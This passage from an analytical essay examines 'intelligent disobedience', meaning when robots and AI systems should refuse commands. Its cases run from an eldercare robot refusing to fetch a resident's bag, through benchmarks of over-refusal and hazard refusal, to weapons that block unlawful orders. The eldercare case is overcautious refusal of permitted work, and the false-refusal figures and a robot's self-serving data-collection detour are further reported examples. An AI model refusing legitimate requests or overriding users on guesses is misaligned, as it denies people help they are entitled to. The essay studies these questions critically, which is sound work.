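The crossing is an easy case, because almost nobody wants to walk into a car. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, apply the same five steps to a harder one. Their proposal, written for a robotics conference's ethics competition, describes a fictional resident called Mohammed who has respiratory problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The bag may contain cigarettes, so the robot offers him chewing gum instead. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants to smoke and refuses.

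The robot needs the home's rules and information about Mohammed's health to have the right global objectives. It needs microphones, speech recognition and enough conversational skill to learn his local objective, which is to relax. It also needs cameras and depth sensors to navigate and recognize objects, but these will not show what is inside a closed bag.

Plan recognition therefore depends on a model of Mohammed. The robot's list of things that might relax him consists of gum, meditation and cigarettes. He has turned down the gum, which was closer than the bag, so the robot infers that he wants cigarettes. In the consistency check, it has to consider both his lungs and his depression, which a refusal could make worse. In mediation, it has to predict how he will take the answer. If a visitor made the same request, the robot would say only that smoking is not allowed, whereas it would also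 offer Mohammed gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse.

Paster and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their framework. The bag might hold a phone that Mohammed wants for entertainment. He might not share the robot's aim of keeping him healthy, and might prefer to smoke. The framework gives no guidance on handling several people with conflicting aims, and it leaves designers to decide which ethical principles the robot should follow.

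The proposal does not make a good case for refusing Mohammed. He probably knows that smoking is bad for his lungs, so if he has decision-making capacity, refusing for the sake of his health is hard paternalism. The home's ban is a better reason, but fetching a bag does not break it. The robot also treats his insistence as evidence of a forbidden plan, although people have many reasons for wanting their own belongings. It could ask him what he needs from the bag, or bring it and remind him of the rule.

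### Disobedience by level of autonomy

How far a robot can depart from its instructions depends partly on how much it does by itself. Mirsky adapts the levels used for self-driving cars into a scale from 0 to 5 and gives an example of disobedience at each level.

| Level of autonomy | What the machine does | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0: None | Follows a fixed routine | A factory arm stops because of a faulty motor, which only looks like disobedience |
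| 1: Support | Supports what a person is doing | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction |
| 2: Occasional | Does well-defined parts of a task alone | A robot vacuum refuses to go on cleaning when a small animal is in its path |
| 3: Limited | Works alone in some conditions and can hand control back | A surgical robot pauses a human operator's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
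| 4: Full, under constraints | Works alone within limits, and people can override it | A warehouse robot drives through a restricted safety zone in an emergency |
| 5: Full | Works alone in all conditions | A farm-management system switches to a type of plant outside its original mission |

The scale measures a machine's independence, not how much control a person loses when it disobeys. The vacuum at level 2 only refuses, whereas the grammar checker's correction at level 1 is a machine override. That is hard to reconcile with Mirsky's statement that the user decides at this level whether to accept a correction. Guide dogs appear at level 2 when they refuse to step into the road and at level 3 when they pull their handlers around an obstacle.

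The reasons for disobeying also change along the scale. The vacuum protects an animal and the surgical robot protects a patient, but nobody is in danger in the farm example, so preventing harm doesn't justify the system choosing a new crop.

Mirsky notes that disobedience at levels 4 and 5 is rare in current machines and proposes limits on research into it. Researchers should start with robots that share their users' aims, such as guides, and define clearly where a robot may act by itself, while human designers keep ultimate control. Mirsky also warns that the capacity to disobey needs safeguards, because someone might exploit it to make a machine override its other safeguards.

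### Rebel agents and the ability to obey

Alexandra Coman and David Aha use a broader idea, the "rebel agent". Mirsky and Stone (2021) describe it in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* as an artificial agent that can refuse the goals or plans it has been given, or oppose the behaviour or attitudes of others. Coman and Aha's scenarios feature a robot that moves furniture, a personal assistant and an observer on a hiring committee. They divide a rebellion into four stages: lead-up, deliberation, act and aftermath.

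The five steps at the crossing mostly leave out the last two stages. Mirsky and Stone acknowledge that a guide robot that chooses another route still has to take it in a way the handler can understand and accept.

A rebel agent may disobey for reasons other than helping the user. It may misunderstand an order and disobey by accident, or it may have aims of its own. Mirsky and Stone suggest that an assistive robot might sometimes use its sensors to gather research data, although this does not help its handler. They count disobedience as intelligent only when it is on the handler's behalf. This restriction matters because a robot that takes a detour to collect data for its maker serves the maker at the user's expense, and the case for refusing harmful commands does not justify such a detour.

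Thomas Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz argue in their 2022 paper, *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, that an agent must understand an instruction in order to disobey it, as Mirsky reports. This affects how researchers should test robots, because a robot that stands still when someone tells it to do something dangerous might be refusing, or it might not know how to do what it was told.

### Robots that run on large models

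Briggs and Scheutz wrote their robot's rules by hand. Many robots of 2025 and 2026 instead run on one of two kinds of large model. A vision-language model takes in text along with images from the robot's cameras, then selects from a list of movements, to which researchers can add "refuse" as an option. A vision-language-action model outputs the arm's movements directly and cannot refuse in words. It learns by imitating demonstrations of tasks, which do not normally include refusals.

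Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested both kinds in 91 simulated household scenes where carrying out the command would cause harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. They included 12 similar scenes with no hazard. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, stayed still in 4.4% of the hazardous trials, but it could not complete any of the harmless tasks. By Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz's standard, that is weak evidence of refusal. Chang and colleagues also trained another such model, π0.5, to do the tasks better, using only harmless examples. The share of hazardous trials in which it caused harm rose from 19.0% to 34.6%.

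The twelve vision-language models had a different problem, in that most recognized hazardous commands but often did not refuse them. When Chang and colleagues asked only whether a command was risky, ten models labeled more than 87% of the hazardous commands risky. When the same models controlled the robot, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70% of trials. On average, the twelve refused in 27.3% of trials, caused harm in 37.4% and failed at the task in the rest. In about half of the harmful trials, the model's written notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

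The models did worst when the command sounded innocent and only the picture showed the danger. They caused harm in 49.7% of those trials, compared with 25.2% when the original command described the harm. This is a problem for supporters of refusal, because users most need a robot to notice a danger they have missed when the command sounds innocent. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings raised refusals to 36.6%, which suggests that part of the problem is attention rather than knowledge.

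*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with five tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. Seven models refused 73% of the harmful requests when a user asked for instructions in text, but only 18–25% when the models controlled a simulated two-armed robot. Six of the models then controlled a real one, and refused in 18% of the 612 trials in which they directed the position of its grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but never refused when it controlled the real robot. In the 174 real trials where models obeyed the burner command, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability.

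Even some of the refusals are doubtful. The task with the most refusals was stabbing a baby doll (70 of 118 trials), which injures nobody. In 35 of the 69 cases where a model refused before moving, it did so because the doll might be a real infant. That is a sensible precaution if the model cannot tell, but it reflects poor visual recognition as much as good judgement about harm.

Training can make a robot much less likely to carry out hazardous commands. In tests on a real arm, *HazardArena* (2026) compared a model trained only on safe tasks with one whose training also included refusals. The first completed 39.6% of the hazardous commands and the second only 0.4%, while success on safe commands was about the same, at 46.0% and 47.4%. The tests covered five families of tasks, and the commands named the hazard, as Chang and colleagues point out. A robot trained this way might still obey a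 command that doesn't mention the hazard, such as an instruction to close a microwave when a cat is inside.

Models also tend to go ahead when a command is ambiguous, impossible or based on a false premise. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 such instructions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for planning robots' actions, held back on 16.5%. Newer models may do better, but these are mostly failures of the simplest tests, which check whether the robot knows what to do and can do it.

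### False refusals in a hospital room

Refusal rates on harmful commands mean little unless researchers also measure how often the robot refuses harmless ones. Nakao and Takemoto (2026) measured both in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They had 72 language models plan the actions of a robot in a simulated patient room. The 270 harmful instructions included ignoring an emergency alarm and giving one patient another's medicine. They then had a model rewrite each instruction into a harmless one with similar wording.

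On average, the 72 models responded unethically to 54.4% of the harmful instructions and refused 11.9% of the harmless ones. The median rate of unethical responses was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights. Overall, the models that were safer on harmful instructions did not refuse more harmless ones. Within the Claude and Gemini families, the safer versions did tend to refuse more harmless instructions, but this finding is tentative because each family had only seven models.

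Adding a reminder to behave responsibly reduced unethical responses only from 90.1% to 84.6% among the 17 least safe models. It also made one small medical model refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, which would make the model useless as an attendant.

Some of the harmful instructions also show why Briggs and Scheutz included a test for social role. One is to increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine immediately. This request is alarming from a visitor, but it may be urgent and correct from the nurse in charge, and a robot that refused it then could kill the patient. The robot cannot tell which case it is from the wording alone.

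### Setting a price on each error

A robot that is unsure can also ask. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, proposes a method for choosing between obeying, asking and refusing. A language model judges an instruction several times, and a statistical formula turns its answers into probabilities that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. The robot's operator sets a cost for each possible response, and the robot picks the response with the lowest expected cost. Derner uses these costs:

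| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Obey** | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| **Ask** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Refuse** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the instruction is either clear or unsafe, and *p* is the probability that it is clear. The expected loss is 20(1 − *p*) for obeying, *p* + 2(1 − *p*) for asking, and 4*p* for refusing. Obeying has the lowest expected loss only if *p* is above 18/19, or about 95%, and refusing has the lowest if *p* is below 40%. In between, the robot should ask. If the loss from an unsafe action were 5 instead of 20, the robot would obey whenever *p* was above 75%.

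With this method, small language models carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in Derner's tests. On household instructions, the average penalty per decision was 0.28, compared with 0.57–0.83 for three simpler approaches. The method needed eleven model responses per decision instead of one. The models also worked from written descriptions of each scene, so they did not have to recognize objects in camera images.

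How heavily to weigh needless refusals against injuries is a moral choice. Derner leaves it to the operator, but if only the user could get hurt, the argument for giving her the final say implies that she should make that choice. She might consider a needless refusal worse than a bruise.

### If the robot is wrong about the scene or the person

One objection to letting robots refuse commands is that a robot that can overlook a hazard, such as a cat, will also refuse some safe commands. These two errors count differently against refusal. A robot that overlooks a hazard and obeys does what an always-obedient robot would have done, so missed hazards are not in themselves a reason to prefer obedience. They become one if the user comes to rely on the robot and stops checking for herself. Guide-dog handlers avoid this at crossings by judging the traffic themselves and treating the dog's refusal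 as a backup.

The main drawback of letting robots refuse commands is that they will sometimes refuse harmless ones. At Nakao and Takemoto's average rate, a person who gave 100 harmless commands a day would meet about twelve refusals. The rate would probably be lower in everyday use, because the harmless commands in the test closely resembled harmful ones, but even two or three refusals a day could be maddening for someone who needs the robot's help to get dressed. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when a guide robot wrongly stops halfway across a road and leaves its handler in traffic.

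The robot may also misread the person's aim. Supporters of refusal can reply that it should ask first, and Mirsky and Stone would judge a robot partly by how often it resolves a conflict without disobeying. But some refusals depend much more than others on reading the person's aim correctly. The guide robot can be wrong about where its handler is going and still be right to stop for the car, whereas the refusal to fetch Mohammed's bag rests entirely on a guess about what he wants from the bag. The case for refusal is strongest when the robot can identify a danger in the surroundings, and it weakens as the robot relies more on guesses about what the user wants.

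### Cases that no rule covers

Another objection is that no list of norms can cover everything. Briggs and Scheutz's robot recognized the danger of the table edge because they had written a rule about edges. Someone would have to write more rules for hot pans, loose rugs and medicine bottles within a child's reach. Briggs and colleagues concede that automated moral reasoning scales badly and adapts poorly to context, and that norms vary between cultures.

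Gaps in the list are less damaging than they seem, because a robot with no rule for a situation will usually obey. Overly broad rules cause more trouble because they make the robot refuse commands it should obey, and the rule about possible harm is very broad. An exception let the robot at the table edge avoid this problem, but its programmers had to foresee that it might need one.

Large models could fill the gaps, because they contain information about far more hazards than anyone could list. Briggs and colleagues still want robots to represent their principles explicitly, since a robot cannot justify a refusal by citing a principle it never learned. Engineers could combine the two by writing explicit rules for a few serious, familiar dangers and using a model to judge the rest.

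The results from Chang and colleagues suggest making that judgement a separate step, because the models were much better at recognizing risk when asked about it than when controlling the arm. However, the researchers asked only about hazardous commands, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. Before engineers build such a check into a robot, they need to know how often it would also flag harmless situations, such as an empty microwave.

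## The case for weapons that refuse unlawful orders

Soldiers have a duty to obey lawful orders, and in Britain disobeying one can bring up to ten years in prison. But the law of war also requires soldiers to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to torture a prisoner, and following orders does not excuse a soldier who carries one out. Grimal and Pollard (2021), in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, argue that machines should have the same duty to refuse, so a drone ordered to strike a building full of civilians should refuse just as a pilot must.

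Most soldiers are not lawyers, so the law requires them to refuse only orders that are obviously unlawful. A pilot must refuse to bomb an ordinary block of flats. But if there is an enemy headquarters in the basement, the order may be unlawful without being obviously so, and a pilot who refuses it risks a court-martial.

### An American lieutenant and a German major

Countries disagree about how far the duty to refuse orders goes. Grimal and Pollard compare the rules of nine of them. American, British and Philippine soldiers have to separate lawful orders from unlawful ones. Canada's code describes a manifestly unlawful order as one that "shocks the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person". Germany's manual goes much further, telling soldiers not to carry out an order that violates human dignity, is of no use for military service, or nobody could reasonably expect them to execute.

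First Lieutenant Ehren Watada of the US Army refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he believed the war was illegal, which in his view made any order he received there illegal too. The court would not let him argue this, because it treated the decision to send troops abroad as a political question outside its power. He left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge.

The German major had refused to work on a NATO computing project that might support the same war. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court found the war's legality doubtful and acquitted him because the constitution protects freedom of conscience. The court held that soldiers owe a "thinking" obedience and that the major could ask for a different task.

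The two cases show that a designer who wants to copy "the soldier's duty" must first choose which country's version to copy. They do not show when a drone should hold fire, because neither officer had been ordered to attack a particular target. The German version is also hard to transfer to a machine. Grimal and Pollard list three main reasons for disobeying an order: preventing a wrong, following one's conscience and avoiding harm to oneself. They think only the first applies to a machine, but the major won his case on grounds of conscience. They also reject human dignity as a test for machines, because nobody has defined it precisely enough to program and because war itself is undignified.

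### A machine without fear or anger

Soldiers who know that an order is unlawful may still obey it. If they refuse, they may lose their career and their comrades' respect, and they cannot be sure that a court will side with them. A machine has no career or comrades, which is one reason Grimal and Pollard think it could be better at refusing.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made a broader version of this argument in his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) describes and criticizes it. Arkin starts from the fact that soldiers often break the laws of war, and cites a US Army mental health survey of soldiers returning from Iraq that recorded permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. He argues that a robot could therefore improve on soldiers without being perfect. It would not act out of anger, fear or frustration. It could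 have better sensors than a soldier and process information faster, and engineers could make it more cautious about harm to civilians.

Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor" that checks actions proposed by another part of the robot's software before the weapon can fire. It allows a lethal shot only if the rules of engagement (a military's instructions on when its forces may use force) call for the shot and the laws of war don't forbid it. It also estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and firing position that would reduce it. If no option is acceptable, the robot holds fire. The robot therefore tends not to fire when no rule applies, whereas Briggs and Scheutz's household robot usually obeys in that situation.

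The lack of emotion is not an advantage in itself. *Warfare* (2026) reports that Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command praised military robots in similar terms in 2005: "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." A soldier may refuse to take part in a massacre because it horrifies him or because he fears prison, but a robot will take part unless someone has built in a check that works. Arkin's argument therefore depends almost entirely on the governor.

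### Robot rules of engagement

Arkin's governor mainly restrains what the robot itself proposes to do. Grimal and Pollard want a machine that also checks the orders people give. It could be a missile, an unarmed scout or a program in a command centre.

The legal argument starts from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. If a commander has a machine that can check a target better than people can, using it may be one of those precautions. The check is of little use unless the machine can refuse to attack. Grimal and Pollard imagine a missile that detects a hospital beside its target and destroys itself before it arrives.

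The word "feasible" still leaves the commander some choice. Suppose a soldier has one ordinary grenade and one that checks for civilians before it explodes. If he always had to use the less harmful weapon, he would have to use the second grenade at once, even if he was about to enter a crowded district where it could save more lives.

Grimal and Pollard call their procedure "robot rules of engagement". It has four stages:

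1. **Authentication:** the machine checks that the order comes from someone entitled to give it.
2. **Basic rules of war:** three separate programs keep checking whether the target is military (distinction), whether the civilian harm would be excessive (proportionality), and whether the attackers have done everything practicable to reduce that harm (precautions).
3. **Wider law and doctrine:** the machine compares the order with other treaties, human rights law, the customs of war and the military's own manuals and rules of engagement. It also looks for signs that the person is acting out of revenge or self-preservation.
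4. **Refusal or compliance:** if the order fails a check, the machine refuses. If not, it lets the order proceed and can keep repeating the checks until the attack is over.

The machine can refuse in three ways. In a passive refusal, it tells the person what is wrong and lets them give a similar order. In an active refusal, it rejects the order immediately but will still consider similar ones. In a preventative refusal, it rejects the order and blocks similar orders in future.

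Grimal and Pollard's diagram of these stages misstates the proportionality test in two ways. First, it compares the value of the target with the expected military advantage, which leaves out civilians altogether. The correct rule, which appears earlier in their article, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Second, the diagram reverses the answers, so that an "excessive" result lets the attack go ahead. The argument does not depend on these slips, but a machine programmed from the diagram would be dangerous. A slip in software could affect every weapon that runs it, whereas a soldier who misremembers a rule makes one bad decision at a time.

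### A pilot fires a missile

In one of Grimal and Pollard's scenarios, a pilot in an air battle decides to fire at an enemy aircraft. The software accepts the order as genuine because the pilot logged in at the start of the shift, and it confirms that the target is hostile. Its assessment of proportionality will usually match the pilot's too. But bad weather or a navigational error may have kept the pilot from realizing that civilians below are at serious risk. In that case the software refuses, passively or actively, and the pilot can reconsider.

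If the software finds no such problem, it checks whether the missile is a suitable weapon and whether the pilot has done what is practicable to protect civilians. There may be no time for the third stage, but if there is, the software might discover that the aircraft has entered a no-fly zone. Grimal and Pollard also mention that falling debris could endanger troops on the ground, but proportionality covers only civilians, so a refusal for that reason would have to be based on the military's own rules.

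This is the most persuasive use of their procedure, because the pilot is in much the same position as the blind pedestrian at the crossing. The machine has a fact that the pilot lacks and would probably want to know. Grimal and Pollard think the same checks might have saved the Iranian airliner that the American warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. They concede that the checks could slightly increase the danger to the pilot. Even a short delay could be fatal in a dogfight, so it matters a great deal how often the software wrongly refuses.

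### Lawful orders given for bad reasons

Grimal and Pollard's machine could also refuse a lawful order if it found that the person had given the order by mistake, out of revenge or to save himself. This goes well beyond a soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders.

It isn't clear how a machine would detect revenge. Grimal and Pollard suggest that it might notice when a lawful order conflicts with the rules of engagement, for example because those rules prohibit attacking a certain kind of target. But that conflict is reason enough to refuse, whatever the officer's motive. Rules of engagement come from higher command, so a machine that enforces them is following a more senior order.

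Motive alone is a much weaker reason to refuse an order. An officer who has just lost friends may hate the enemy and still order a strike that the surviving soldiers need. If the strike is lawful and within the rules of engagement, a machine that blocks it because the officer is angry makes a false refusal, and the soldiers stay under fire. An angry officer is more likely to misjudge a target, so signs of anger could be a reason to check the target again, but they don't show that the strike is wrong.

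### An order to launch nuclear weapons

In the most extreme scenario, two nuclear powers are at war and the president of one orders a nuclear attack. The order reaches a submarine commander and a general who oversees at least two other launch sites. Then all communications fail, so nobody can find out whether the order still stands. One crew might refuse while another launches.

Suppose the submarine has a machine that checks orders, and codes show that the order is genuine. The machine refuses if the target is a civilian population or if nothing suggests a military target. An attack on a military base might be lawful, since the International Court of Justice did not rule out in 1996 that nuclear weapons could be used lawfully in some cases. The machine should still stop the launch if another weapon would have a similar effect, at least until it has more information. It should not intervene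 if it had established, before communications failed, that the country had tried every other suitable means.

Grimal and Pollard recommend only passive refusal here, as "a word of caution" to the commander. They expect people to keep control of strategic decisions, and they doubt that states would adopt a machine that could block a launch completely. But a passive refusal works by warning the person who gave the order. Because the submarine cannot reach the president, the warning would go to the commander, who would have to decide alone.

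The proportionality check also has a problem. Grimal and Pollard suggest it might count as satisfied if senior command has authorized the launch and all the expected civilian harm, but the machine would then be accepting the judgement of the people it was meant to check.

Their other suggestion, to check the order as early as possible, is better. The "football", the case of launch equipment that accompanies the American president, could contain a machine that does this. It could question a mistaken order before anyone else received it, while the president was still there to answer.

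### Can a machine judge proportionality?

To apply the second stage, a machine has to compare civilian deaths with military advantage, which have no common unit. Grimal and Pollard think designers can assign numerical values to people and objects, and that machines could not assess proportionality without them. But they also cite the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, who thinks nobody can compare the two quantitatively and that opposing sides are unlikely to agree on the values.

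Armies put numbers on expected civilian deaths mainly to decide who must approve a strike. In Afghanistan in 2008, the decision on an urban strike with an expected toll of 35 reportedly went as high as the US Secretary of Defense, according to Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. A drone could apply a similar limit by estimating the deaths and refusing to strike until someone senior enough approved. A person with the authority to decide would then judge whether 35 deaths were excessive, which the limit itself could not show. The limit would have to stay secret, since an enemy who knew it could keep enough civilians nearby to provoke a refusal.

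*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) offers a way to avoid the comparison. In its design, a "legal interlock" blocks any attack outside the mission plan, while the commander and a legal officer judge distinction and proportionality. This would be much easier to build, but it would not stop a drone from hitting a building full of civilians if an officer had put the building in the plan.

Supporters of refusal could also limit it to obvious cases. A machine does not need an exact formula for weighing civilian harm against military gain to classify destroying a crowded hospital to kill one rifleman as excessive. Soldiers have a duty to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders for a similar reason. This seems the most defensible version of the proposal, although it gives up much of what Grimal and Pollard want, a machine that works like a military lawyer.

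### Can a machine follow vague law?

Proportionality is one example of a wider difficulty. Words such as "excessive" and "feasible" are open-textured, so no definition settles in advance everything they cover. Schieman compares two kinds of rule. "If the dishwasher is empty, rinse your dish and place it into the dishwasher" specifies exactly when a machine should act and what it should do. "You should always treat people with respect" covers more situations than anyone could list. The laws of war fall in between. Some permit actions, while others require or forbid them. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, likewise doubts that the law is detailed enough to turn into a program.

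Schieman adds that soldiers who break the law usually understand what it requires. In his comparison, Arkin counts their violations but overlooks this understanding, which a robot would need before it could do better than they do.

Language models weaken the objection about programming. They can work with a rule written in ordinary words, so nobody has to translate "excessive" into code. But a model may state a rule correctly and still apply it badly.

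### Tests of language models

Models are good at refusing when someone openly asks for a war crime. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts that asked for violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, refused more than 98%. Real unlawful orders are often less explicit, since an officer is more likely to give a drone coordinates than to tell it that the people there are civilians.

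Models also answer questions about the rules fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations. The listed models answered between 81.1% and 95.4% correctly. One sample question describes a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. That answer only restates the rule, so the question doesn't test whether a model can judge if 15 deaths would be excessive.

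Johns and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some legitimate questions about when forces may fire, apparently because of phrases such as "hostile intent". These false refusals were rare, but a weapon that refused orders because of such phrases could fail its own side when soldiers needed it.

In October 2025, Drinkall published 90 simulated crises in which nobody asked the AI models to break the law. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and Gemini 2.5, from 2025, each played 30 of them. In each crisis, one model played six countries over 14 turns and chose from 30 actions, which ranged from sending messages to bombing a hospital. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets, and five on sites with both uses, such as bridges and power stations.

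All three models sometimes attacked civilian targets. Llama 3.1 did so in 66.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in 16.7%. The average number of civilian strikes per simulation was 3.47 for Llama 3.1, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models' choices became more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the deaths from each type of strike on a civilian or mixed-use site. The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

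Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged the models to attack. The simulations also had no human players, so they cannot show whether machines would do better than soldiers, which is all Arkin's argument requires. Because the models chose their own targets, the simulations did not test whether they would refuse an officer's unlawful order. A model that proposes a bad strike might still reject it when asked to check it, just as models in the household tests recognized hazards better when asked about them directly.

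*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in January and February 2026. It turned 136 real conflicts since 1945 into anonymous scenarios and had the models recommend what to do. Experts in military law wrote checklists for scoring the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the instances where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. The scores may be somewhat generous to the top models, because three of the tested models applied the checklists.

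Three small models that could run on a laptop did far worse, with compliance between 31.0% and 38.5%. Compressing them to save memory lowered compliance further, and Llama 3.2 3B fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. This is a serious problem for weapons that refuse orders, because if an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone has to rely on its onboard computer and no person can correct it.

The tests also suggest that a high refusal rate is a poor sign of respect for the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1%, yet Claude complied with the law more often. All three proprietary models refused scenarios from the Arab–Israeli conflict. No model refused any from the former Soviet region, although Li and colleagues judged the violence there to be just as severe. The models seem to have reacted more to politically sensitive topics than to unlawful attacks.

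To test Arkin's claim directly, a better study would mix a few unlawful orders into many lawful ones and count both the unlawful orders obeyed and the lawful ones refused, as Nakao and Takemoto did for hospital robots. It should hide the evidence of illegality in sensor data instead of stating it in the order, and have experienced officers respond to the same orders.

### When the state's own rules are unlawful

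A machine that follows its rules perfectly may still have bad rules. In one of Grimal and Pollard's scenarios, a robot is ordered to obtain information from enemy fighters "by any means necessary". It should ask what this means, and if nobody can answer, it should assume that only lawful means are allowed. But the military's manual might permit torture. They cite the United States under President George W. Bush, when the government tried to narrow the definition of torture to justify harsh interrogations.

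They reply that the robot should rank treaties above military manuals. A manual may explain a treaty or add stricter limits, but it may not weaken the treaty. The robot would therefore refuse to torture anyone, even if a manual allowed it.

This works only if the state programs the ranking into the machine. Grimal and Pollard accept that each state would adapt the procedure to its own practice, and that some might use machines to make sure people follow orders. Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of new weapons, but each state reviews its own, and the United States has not joined the treaty.

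Bellaby argues that a programmed weapon can act only within the limits its makers set, so it cannot independently reject them, and that a weapon that could reject them would be too unpredictable for any army to use. Supporters of refusal can answer that a weapon does not need such independence to stop an officer who breaks the state's own rules. That is a benefit if those rules are lawful. But a government with unlawful rules still depends on soldiers who might refuse to carry them out, and it would no longer face that risk if it replaced them with machines that followed its rules.

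## The case for leaving both attack and restraint to people

A government that replaces its soldiers with machines loses people who might hold fire even when the law lets them shoot. For that reason alone, some opponents of autonomous weapons would keep a person in charge of every attack, even if machines obeyed the law better than soldiers do. Others object to weapons that refuse orders, arguing that such a weapon takes over a legal duty that belongs to the officer, or that an enemy can learn to trigger its refusals.

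### The freedom to spare a lawful target

When George Orwell was fighting in the Spanish Civil War, an enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law of war allowed Orwell to kill him, and Orwell had come to Spain to shoot "Fascists". But he held fire, partly because a man holding up his trousers, he wrote, is "visibly a fellow-creature".

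Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, use this story from the philosopher Michael Walzer to argue against autonomous weapons. They grant that such weapons may follow the law as well as soldiers do, or better. But the law of war permits force against lawful targets and never requires it. A soldier with a lawful target in view may still decide not to attack, and so may anyone above them in the chain of command. If a weapon picks its targets and fires with nobody able to step in, nobody can make that decision. An army of such weapons might use all the force the law permits, against every lawful target, all the time.

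Other critics object that machines cannot feel compassion. Shany and Shereshevsky see some merit in this, but they acknowledge the usual reply that soldiers can also be angry and cruel. They therefore base their case on the soldier's ability to choose not to fire, whether from pity, principle or "sheer whim". They argue that this choice makes the soldier more than a cog in a machine and lets the enemy hope to live, and they regard both as part of human dignity.

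The commander who sends out an autonomous weapon also makes a choice, and so do its programmers. But they choose before anyone has seen the particular target, so nobody can decide at the last moment to hold fire. A programmer might think of sparing soldiers who are bathing, but would probably not think of sparing a soldier who is running while holding up his trousers.

The appeal to whim weakens this argument. A weapon that spared one lawful target in a hundred at random would also give enemy soldiers some hope, and the man on the trench could not tell whether chance or mercy had saved him. Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that nobody would have chosen to spare him. That is true, but the loss is more to the person who fires than to the target. The argument also applies unevenly to existing weapons. A gun crew that shells a set of coordinates several kilometres away can refuse to fire, but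 it never sees the people it is shelling.

Mercy can also do harm. Orwell presumed that the man was carrying a message to an officer, and that message might have led to deaths on Orwell's own side.

Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that the case for human control could fail if machines greatly reduced the harm of war, though they don't say how large the reduction would have to be. They also acknowledge that engineers might build a weapon that imitates human restraint and sometimes spares lawful targets, which would weaken the argument. But they see few signs that states plan to build one, and a machine that copied soldiers might copy their fear and hatred too. Language models make such a weapon more plausible, because a commander could tell one in ordinary words to spare people who pose no threat.

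They look for a ban on autonomous weapons in human rights law and the Martens clause, though they don't claim that existing law clearly contains one. The Martens clause, which is more than a century old, appeals to "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. They admit that states may not accept this argument. Key states rejected a similar one from the Red Cross, which used general principles to derive a duty to use the least harmful means against lawful targets.

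The argument is about who decides to attack, so it has less bearing on refusal than it might seem to. In the drone case, the officer chose the building and could have spared it. If the drone then refuses to strike, it takes away no one's opportunity for mercy, and it gives the people inside a second chance of being spared. Someone could accept everything Shany and Shereshevsky say and still want a machine that blocks unlawful strikes, as long as a person decides on every lawful one. Their objection applies to a weapon that chooses its own targets and refuses only the unlawful ones, because that weapon would have shot Orwell's runner.

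### Does a blocked officer obey the law?

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel objects to machines having a veto. The essay is about "agentic refusal", in which a system rejects or departs from an instruction in order to stay in line with a higher goal. Many people already support this without using the term when they call for failsafes and self-destruct mechanisms. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order.

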